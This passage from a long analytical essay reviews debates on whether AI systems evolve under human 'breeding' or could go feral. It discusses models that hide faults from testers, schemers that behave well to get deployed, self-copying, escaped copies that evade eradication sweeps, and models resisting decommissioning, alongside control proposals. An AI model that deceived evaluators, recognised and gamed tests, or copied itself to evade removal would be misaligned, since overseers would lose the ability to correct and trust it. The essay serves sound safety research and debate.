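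Another difference matters more for traits like flattery. An air crash is sudden, public and easy to trace to an airline, but users may not notice a chatbot slowly making them dependent, and they may rate it highly. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a later essay by Boudry, mentions a closer comparison, cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. Competition between those companies did not make cigarettes less addictive.

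An AI system that understood how people select it might also hide the traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich reply that only a system that was already selfish would do this, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, they add, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The first reply is sound, though training could produce the first selfish system by accident. The second is weaker, because developers can't select against hidden traits. Harris's result, in which deception persists alongside perfect capability, doesn't settle the matter either, because Harris assumes that deceiving evaluators is advantageous.

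Boudry and Friederich accept much of Hendrycks's argument when it is applied to AI that reproduces without supervision. Such AI would resemble domestic animals that escape, breed on their own and go feral. If AI systems copied themselves and competed for computing power and money, many generations of selection could make them seek dominance and resist shutdown. The two philosophers doubt that today's AI market works this way. They also think that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind even without people directing it.

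### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI is closer to going feral than Boudry and Friederich suggest, and made their case in PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral.

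Some of their evidence about ecosystems comes from experiments with self-copying programs. In Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, small programs compete for memory and processing time, and no one defines success for them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby programs. Their hosts became resistant, and further parasites evolved that exploited the first ones. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats then invaded them. None of this required much intelligence, just as the rabies virus needs none to change a mammal's behaviour in ways that help the virus spread.

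Ray's programs copied themselves from the start, so Tierra is good evidence of what can happen once programs copy themselves but poor evidence of how likely AI models are to reach that point. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that people still maintain AI systems and that self-improving ones mostly run in isolated test environments. They also consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe.

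But they think some research is moving towards an ecosystem, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents modify their own code. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents become parents. He is right that this is a breeding programme, even if the agents do some of the breeder's work.

### Thousands of breeders

Open-weight models are harder to classify, because thousands of people copy and modify them with nobody in charge. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, quoted by Boudry, say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that it is still breeding, even with many breeders. He points out that medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless decisions, often unconscious, by people who wanted different things and had no central programme. He adds that such varied preferences make it less likely that AI systems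 will all converge on one selfish type.

Dog breeding only partly supports his view. Breeders wanted different sizes, coats and speeds, and dogs now vary enormously in all three. But most breeders wanted dogs that would tolerate people, and most dogs do. A trait can converge when breeders agree about it, however many breeders there are. Similarly, if most users enjoy hearing that they are right, thousands of independent developers could make models that differ in almost everything except their tendency to agree with users.

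Later users can also reverse a developer's selection. A company may release only its most cautious model, but a social media platform may then pick the derivative that keeps people scrolling, and a criminal may pick the one that best evades filters. This is plausible because refusals often weakened in the fine-tuning experiments, even when the new training data were harmless.

Boudry accepts that this can happen but blames the people who do the choosing. He sees no blind evolution in either case, because the platform wants profits and the criminal wants victims. That fairly describes a platform that sets out to make its chatbot addictive, but it fits less well if the platform just keeps whichever version has the best usage figures and never asks why. A law against designing addictive chatbots might stop the first platform but not the second.

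### Breeding for intelligence

One objection from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry is that people select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could narrow the cognitive gap that lets people stay in charge. The colour of a cow's coat and the taste of its milk don't affect a farmer's ability to control it. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says in its announcement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape.

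Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control, even though the computers now play far better than any grandmaster. He thinks a desire to survive or dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess computers are a poor test, because skill at chess is of little use outside chess. An agent that can plan, persuade people and write software has skills that would help it evade control, but it may not be inclined to use them that way. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mostly discuss what more capable systems could do, and Boudry mostly discusses what they would be inclined to do, so both could be right.

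People still disagree about whether AI systems can be selected for obedience as successfully as for ability. Shepherds selected for both in sheepdogs, but they could easily tell when a dog disobeyed, and the dogs were less intelligent than their owners.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry's essay reached a wider audience in May 2026, when Quillette published it as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. PNAS later published a condensed version as a commentary. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. They argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because testers will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour (their phenotype) and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

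The arithmetic supports them. If a model fails at random in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ test conversations reveal no failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, 100,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A model that holds 100 million conversations a day will then fail this way about 100 times a day. Testers can improve the odds by looking for situations in which a failure is likely, but they have to think of those situations first.

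Boudry grants that this carries some risk, but answers that breeders almost always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs by looks and behaviour, knowing nothing about genes. This shows that people can domesticate what they don't understand, but it is less reassuring about rare failures. A dog with a hidden flaw can bite only the people near it, while a company may run identical copies of a flawed model for millions of users at once. Dog breeders also had many generations to discover their mistakes.

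The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to expand their own abilities. Boudry thinks that current models only imitate the deceptive people in their training data. He adds in his earlier essay that laboratories retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers their fitness. This is probably true of deception that the laboratories catch, but nobody has measured whether models with undetected deceptive habits leave more or fewer descendants.

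Müller and colleagues also cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions. They think this copying could allow uncontrolled evolution but is not yet a result of it.

Their most general argument rests on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, and some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society. Boudry objects that caution can also cause harm. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power that prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID caused far more often. But he takes seriously a narrower rule for truly catastrophic and irreversible risks, so the remaining disagreement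 is largely about whether evolving AI is such a risk.

### Which disagreements are about words?

Whether breeding counts as natural selection depends on how the term is defined. The philosopher Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, regards artificial selection as one type of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich are willing to leave the label open as long as nobody changes its meaning partway through an argument.

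The dispute over "selfish" traits is also mostly about wording. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Boudry thinks describing the plant as manipulating its growers adds nothing. Neither side doubts that growers made the plant more potent because people liked the effect, or that AI systems could change in a similar way.

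Calling the world of open-weight models an ecosystem or a crowd of breeders doesn't change the facts much, but the labels blur the difference between controlling the copying and knowing which traits are being spread. With today's models, people nearly always control the copying but often don't know which traits they are spreading. Boudry's case for domestication is strong on control. But that control gives little protection against traits that spread because people like them without noticing them, such as subtle flattery or a manner that encourages attachment. It gives more protection against open resistance to shutdown, which developers would notice and want to remove.

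Several disagreements are factual, including whether greater ability makes models harder to control, how many serious failures testing misses, how soon AI systems could reproduce without people, and whether anyone could contain them if they did. How much to spend on precautions is partly a question of values, so better evidence would narrow that disagreement but not end it.

### If AI systems went feral

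Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That is limited comfort, since a parasite can still kill a large share of its hosts.

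A reader of his essay argues, more encouragingly, that feral AI systems would start with whatever docility their developers had trained into them. The reader compares them to feral dogs, which descend from tame ones and, even after generations on their own, are less hostile to people than wolves are.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect attempts to eradicate such systems would select for those hardest to eradicate. Suppose a million copies of an escaped agent are running, and 1,000 of them are good at evading detection. Each sweep removes 90% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the evasive ones. After four sweeps, about 756 copies remain, and 87% of them are evasive. The sweeps have removed more than 99.9% of the population, but the next one will remove only about a fifth of what remains. If the survivors copy themselves in the meantime, most of the new copies will be evasive too.

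### Central control of reproduction

By this reasoning, the remedy is to stop AI systems from reproducing on their own. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over the reproduction of AI to be central, absolute and complete. *Robot Evolution* had already proposed in 2021 that evolving robots should reproduce only in a dedicated centre, where people could count them, test the offspring and stop production with a kill switch.

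Central control suits robots better than software, because making a robot requires parts and a factory. Anyone with a large enough disk can copy an open-weight model, and no authority could recall all the copies and derivatives that already exist. Complete control over future models would probably require ending open weights, which would be a considerable loss for people like the hospital's engineers, who adapt models for harmless purposes.

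A single authority would also create a problem, because its blind spots would affect every lineage. Selection could not then correct the error, because no lineage would be free of it, as in Lo and Zhao's model of a faulty evaluator.

The more detailed proposals in the PNAS paper are easier to defend. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want a person to approve any step by which an AI system would deploy or host itself. People could still copy models, but models could not copy themselves, which both sides consider dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would not stop a determined criminal, but it would give companies a clear rule and make accidents less likely.

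Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also want records of where adapters and merged models come from, reviews of these modifications, and routine tests that penalise deception. Developers publish so many derivatives each day that reviewing them all would be a large job. It would make more sense to concentrate on modifications to agents that can act on their own. The warning about imperfect control also applies to tests for deception. If developers keep every model that passes, they will favour models that are good at passing as well as honest ones, so they need to change the tests and keep some of them secret.

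### Measurable thresholds

A week after the July exchange, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argued that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the whole system around a model and looks for five properties:

1. The system can copy itself or create new instances without people.
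2. Prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
3. Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
4. Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement or the need to evade removal select among the variants.
5. The system can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records and meet conditions before release. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and the agent would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

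The list usefully describes what to look for, but some of its properties are more informative than others. Most open-weight models already have heritable changes, variation and some form of selection, so checking for only those three properties would flag nearly everything on Hugging Face. Copying without human involvement separates the feral case from the domesticated one. Lineage records are the most practical proposal and would also help researchers measure heritability, but they would need independent checks, which the self-declared records on Hugging Face lack.

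Despite the title, Rana and Singh give rules without numbers. They don't say how many of the five properties a system may have or how strong each may be. One possible number is $R$, the average number of further copies that an unapproved copy makes before somebody removes it. If $R$ stays below 1, a single escaped copy leads to an expected total, including itself, of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

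That is 2 copies if $R$ is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. A regulator could require developers to show in a contained test that $R$ would stay well below 1. Even that might not be enough, because a population may break limits that its founding agent meets on its own, as Cadotte (2026) shows in *Evolutionary AI Control*. If approved agents keep producing unapproved copies, the number running depends on how many new ones escape each generation as well as on $R$. With $R$ at 0.9 and 100 new escapes per generation, about 1,000 unapproved copies would be running in each generation, even though every line was dying out.

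## Could selection produce a trait that no single training run creates?

Lineage records and limits on copying would matter most if selection could create dangers that developers could not find by checking individual training runs. People turned wolves into dachshunds mostly by choosing which animals to breed. If choosing among AI models were similarly powerful, models in a lineage could come to resist replacement even though every training run in it looked harmless. But if selection can only sort models that training has already produced, developers could find the same danger by inspecting those models one at a time.

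### Spreading, strengthening and building

People who say that selection could favour a trait may mean that selection would make an existing trait more common among models, strengthen it beyond what any model had, or produce a trait that no model had.

Lewontin's conditions are enough for a trait to spread. In the example of the 100 models, the habit of offering further help became common, but no model had it more strongly than its ancestors did.

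Strengthening a trait also requires new heritable differences in every generation and continued selection in the same direction. Suppose a developer makes 20 variants of Heron-Chat, builds the next 20 from the one that flatters most, and repeats this. If flattery scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the top variant will typically be about 9.3 points above the average. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation's average rises by 3.7 points.

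What happens after that depends on why heritability is below 1. The winner may have owed 60% of its lead to luck on the day of the test. In that case the 3.7 points are a lasting gain, and five generations add up to nearly 19 points, about twice the lead of the best original variant. But if each round of fine-tuning removes 60% of whatever excess flattery the lineage has built up, the gain $x$ follows

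$$x_{t+1} = 0.4\,(x_t + 9.3)$$

and levels off at 6.2 points, less than the best original variant already had. Comparing parents with their immediate offspring can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to follow the lineage for several generations.

Building a complex trait is harder still. To hide a fault from testers, a model has to recognise a test, know what the testers would object to, hold the behaviour back and resume it later. Suppose each of these abilities turns up in one variant in 1,000. If each is useful alone, a developer can collect all four in four rounds of about 1,000 variants, but if they are useful only together, finding a variant with all four would take about a trillion attempts. Selection can therefore build a complex trait only if the intermediate steps are useful, or if the models already have most of the abilities.

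### How much information selection supplies

One way to estimate the power of selection is to count bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one model out of $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so selecting it supplies at most that much information. Selecting one model in 1,000 supplies at most about 10 bits, and ten such rounds supply at most about 100.

The limit has a practical meaning. If a fraction $p$ of the variants have some disposition, then however the developer chooses,

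$$P(\text{the chosen model has it}) \le np$$

One round of picking from 1,000 can turn a one-in-a-million disposition into a one-in-a-thousand disposition at best.

Selection on any one trait is usually much weaker than this, because developers choose models for many reasons at once. Suppose flattery has a correlation of 0.1 with the score used to choose a model. The best of 1,000 models will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on that score, but on average only 0.3 above the mean in flattery. The effects of repeated selection also accumulate only along a single line of descent, and most fine-tunes recorded on Hugging Face have just one generation of ancestors.

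Gradient descent receives far more information than selection does. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each attempt at a task, which *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, counts as about one bit. Pretraining provides more, because the model is corrected on every token in the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 across studies.

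| Process | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|
| Picking one model in 1,000, once | 10 bits |
| Doing so ten times in a row | 100 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on 10,000 maths problems, 32 attempts each | 320,000 bits |
| Reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million bits |
| Storage in a model with 8 billion parameters | 29 billion bits |

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage for each token of its training text. At that rate, ten rounds of picking one model in 1,000 supply about as much information as 33 tokens, or a sentence or two.

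### Why a few bits can still matter

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, argues that a few bits of reward can change a strong base model a great deal. Every bit of reward concerns the task, while most of the bits in pretraining go to predicting words that have little to do with any given task. But a few bits can't supply an ability that the base model is many bits away from having, and reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model language from scratch.

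In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on a test of school maths by training only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. That is 208 bits, roughly the information that 21 rounds of picking one model in 1,000 could supply. School maths can't fit into 26 bytes, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in its main maths experiments because Alibaba had pretrained them on data that improves their maths. Morris and colleagues found the 13 numbers by reinforcement learning, so their result shows how small a sufficient change can be, but not that selection would find it.

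In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) used selection to find useful changes to a pretrained model. They created up to 5,000 copies, added random noise to each copy's weights, tested every copy on a task, and combined the best 50 copies' answers by vote. For models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. Specifying which 50 of the 5,000 copies were best takes only about 400 bits.

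Much of the gain came from voting, however. The single best copy did substantially worse than the group of 50, and models trained by reinforcement learning also improved with voting. A good part of the gain was superficial too. On school maths, one Qwen model gained 19 percentage points from laying out its answers correctly and 12 from solving problems it had previously got wrong. The method achieved almost nothing on models without pretraining and failed on the small, old GPT-2.

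Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation. They adapted 18 models by adding one fixed list of numbers to each layer's activations. This raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as an ordinary adapter did. Because the added numbers are the same for every input, the model itself must do any work that depends on the question. The method also works only after enough pretraining. It could get one model to write in only 7 or 8 of 42 non-Latin scripts after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, but in 38 to 41 after 105 billion.

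Gröger and colleagues then tried to find nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or persona, by random search. They made 300 noisy copies of each model and kept the 20 that did best, which amounts to about 4 bits of selection per survivor. The search succeeded most often for behaviours that a wide range of changes could produce, but even in the quarter of cases where that range was widest, it succeeded only 17% of the time. It never found any of the three behaviours that needed the most precise change.

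So selection is probably strong enough to bring out a disposition that pretraining has supplied, if that disposition is easy to reach, but much too weak to create a complicated one from scratch. It could still bring out harmful dispositions, because pretraining data includes a great deal about flattery, manipulation and machines that refuse to be switched off. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. Selection also rarely relies on random noise, because developers choose among candidates that gradient descent has already made very different. When OpenAI approved its sycophantic update in April 2025, the sycophancy came from training, and the yes-or-no decision added at most one bit of information.

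### What testing leaves behind

Testing is developers' most deliberate form of selection. They discard or retrain models that show a fault, so the models that remain either lack the fault or have it undetected.

A test for misalignment can help much more when developers use it to discard models than when they train models to pass it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical developer whose training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended, 10% of the time. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so discarding the failures raises the chance of getting an aligned model to 50%. If the developer instead rewards models for passing during training, and a misaligned model needs only a small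 change to pass, the chance may stay near 10%, because misaligned models learn to pass without becoming aligned.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts the arithmetic but not the general rule. If $A$ means that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

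Training on the test usually makes it less informative, which lowers the first ratio on the right, but may also make more models aligned, which raises the second. If training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the developer would do better than if it discarded the models that fail. A bad test can also do harm, as when a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes favours those that conceal them.

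According to the reply, repeated attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because the same people think of all the training methods. If several methods fail, the rest are probably worse than the developer had hoped. Even by the first essay's account, if only 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, discarding the failures raises the chance that a remaining model is aligned to only about 2%.

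Hidden faults can build up when models that pass a test become the parents of the next generation. Suppose that 80% of a sound model's derivatives are sound, 19% have a fault that the test catches and 1% have a fault that it misses. Hidden faults pass to all descendants, which develop visible faults as often as other models do. If the developer discards every model that fails, 1.2% of the remaining models have hidden faults after one generation and 12% after ten. If the developer retrains the failures instead, and a fifth of them learn to pass without losing the fault, the figures are 4.8% and 39%. Models with hidden faults are no more likely to pass the test than sound models, but the faults accumulate because nothing removes them.

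Changing the test makes hidden faults rarer. If the developer discards models that fail and adds a new test in each generation that catches half of the remaining hidden faults, their share levels off at about 1.3%. Hidden faults would also be rarer if they made models less useful, but they would spread faster if they improved the scores the developer relies on, as undetected cheating might.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a more elaborate version. Each model has a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Models that score well leave more offspring. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, regardless of the model's intent. When scores were unrelated to value, the expected share of deceptive beliefs was a quarter at the start, and selection raised it to 35%. When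 scores matched value perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive.

In another of Eicher's results, deceptive beliefs reached 32% of a population where only 10% of beliefs had come from a "deceptive" cluster. This is less alarming than it looks because the two figures measure different things, since beliefs from the other clusters can also score well and do harm.

Without mutation, stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner. With mutation, it produced test scores 38% higher than the same selection without mutation. Selection therefore strengthened the models' ability to pass the test, but their true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger. Tests that targeted common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when Eicher used them alone. More accurate evaluators reduced deception but also lowered the models' scores. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by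 8.7 percentage points and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher didn't try the measures in pairs, and real models don't hold separate beliefs with fixed values, so the simulation is more useful for identifying mistakes to look for than for predicting how common deception will become.

### Motives that pass the test

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply similar reasoning within a single model. They treat its behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns" (computations that affect what it does) and expect a pattern to gain influence if it causes behaviour that leads training or developers to keep the pattern. Models with very different motives can earn the same reward. One may want the reward itself, another may want long-term power and behave well to get deployed, and a third may have a collection of narrow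 habits. A model's eventual motives also depend on which ones pretraining made likely and which are simplest to represent.

Tests outside training affect which motives survive. Suppose developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward will accept, and the developers will then try to remove the tendency. A model that wants to be deployed will refuse, because getting caught would keep it from being deployed. Testing can therefore remove a motive that training favours, leaving either models with the motives developers intended or schemers, which behave well as a means to later power. Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that schemers may reveal themselves by mistaking a test for a real opportunity.

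This is the best argument that choosing between models could produce a result that training alone would not. But it only explains how scheming could spread, because some of the candidates must already be reasonably competent schemers before testing can favour them. Repeated testing could help create schemers if developers keep changing the training until models pass, because the models may then learn to recognise tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

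Later work has used and qualified the idea. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites it to explain why a model might behave well only when it is monitored. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026), warns that the idea leaves out what models conclude from reflection, which may be the main source of their motives. Models with better memory and more contact with one another may also pick up new motives after deployment, much as people do from their culture.

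A small survey of current open-weight models is somewhat reassuring. *Propensities Please* (2026) tested 13 of them, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, in scenarios where a model could avoid a threat such as decommissioning by misbehaving. The models recognised the scenarios as tests, so a model faking good behaviour should have behaved well and given the test as its reason, but none did. Most either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved despite knowing they were being tested. The scenarios were simple, and the survey relied on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed a model that kept its motives out of that reasoning.

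### Experiments on evolving populations

In the few experiments that allow a direct comparison, selection has mostly been worse than gradient descent at improving models. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (Kumaresan, 2026) uses a 150-million-parameter language model with 16 adapters and a router that picks four of them for each token. Gradient descent trained the adapters throughout. The evolutionary version also removed the worst adapters, replaced them with mutated copies of the best, and transferred part of each removed adapter's weights to a neighbouring adapter.

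This cycle of death and reproduction made the model's perplexity about 3% worse. A better router improved it by about 4%, so the whole system did slightly better than ordinary training, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance with three runs of each version. Someone who compared only the complete systems might have attributed the router's improvement to evolution.

Kumaresan also found that evolutionary search clearly beat gradient descent in a small artificial task where the adapters were already expert and frozen, and only the router had to learn which ones to use. Evolutionary search closed 56% of the gap between random and ideal routing. Gradient descent closed 0.2%, because it gets no information about adapters that the router didn't pick. When the adapters had to learn as well, 6,500 steps of gradient descent easily beat 5,000 steps of evolution followed by 1,500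 of gradient descent. Selection was good at choosing among existing skills but poor at creating them, which fits the bits calculation.

Other designs gave mostly similar results. *EvE* (2026) replaced the usual training algorithm with a population of four when training adapters for a small Qwen model, and ended with a loss about 11% higher. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a system that evolved 32 adapters for 200 generations, rewarding variety as well as quality, and ended with 28 that covered 82% of a grid of possible behaviours. If each generation had as many offspring as parents, choosing 32 survivors out of 64 supplied at most about 60 bits of information per generation, or about two per surviving adapter, while each adapter had 7.4 million weights. In the experiments that evolved maths models by merging, the best descendant did beat the best starting specialist, but it did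 so by recombining skills that gradient descent had already produced.

Few researchers have measured traits they did not select for. Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies of each model on seven tasks, covering maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. Copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others, especially among larger models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can lose earlier abilities when researchers fine-tune them with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Selecting for one skill can therefore affect others. All of these experiments measured skills, and none tested whether selecting for usefulness also changes flattery, attachment or resistance to replacement.

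### How to isolate selection

Researchers could test this by breeding matched lineages. Each lineage would start from the same small base model, draw on the same pool of fine-tuning data, and produce 20 variants per generation for ten generations. The lineages would differ only in how the researchers choose the next parent.

| Choice of parent | What the lineage would reveal |
|---|---|
| Highest user ratings | Change under the suspected pressure |
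| Highest accuracy | Change under a different pressure |
| Chance | Change from fine-tuning and luck alone |
| None: one model gets the same total training | What a single training run produces |

Five lineages for each of the first three rows would take 3,000 short fine-tuning runs, and the last row would take five long ones. If flattery rose as much when parents were picked at random as when users picked them, fine-tuning would explain the rise. If it rose only when users picked the parents, selection would be the cause. *PopuLoRA* (2026) shows how to make the comparison with a single model fair. It gives each adapter in a population the same computing power as a model trained alone, and reports the population's average score rather than that of the adapter that did best on the final test.

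Researchers must give ancestors and descendants the same tests, so they need to keep every generation's weights. *SEAGym* (2026) similarly reruns saved versions of agents that rewrite the software around a language model, using the same 80 tasks each time. One version failed many tasks because of a single error in how the new software built its messages. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed this error, and a researcher who saw only the failures might have mistaken them for a loss of skill.

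The researchers should also retest each winner on new questions, because otherwise luck could look like progress in every generation. A model that comes first has usually been lucky as well as good, so its score is likely to fall on the retest. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) calls the gap between the two scores "selection optimism".

The results could distinguish spreading, strengthening and building. Spreading would raise the average towards the level of the best first-generation variant, and strengthening would raise it past that level. To show building, researchers would need a behaviour they could not bring out of the original base model by any simple means. A good first check would be to apply the fixed push that Gröger and colleagues used to the base model. If the push makes it resist replacement as its distant descendant does, selection probably brought out something already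 there. The check isn't conclusive, because a push can also store a little new information, as when Gröger and colleagues used one to teach models an arbitrary letter cipher.

Imitation is the hardest alternative to exclude. A descendant that argues against its own retirement may be imitating text about AI in its ancestor's training data. Researchers could run the experiment twice, once from a base model trained on ordinary web text and once from an otherwise identical model trained without discussions of AI, a comparison Tice and colleagues have made for a single generation. If resistance grew only in the lineages trained on ordinary text, selection would have amplified an imitation. If it grew in both, the discussions of AI could not have been necessary. Neither set of lineages should train on text written by earlier generations, since a trait could then pass through the data even without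 selection.
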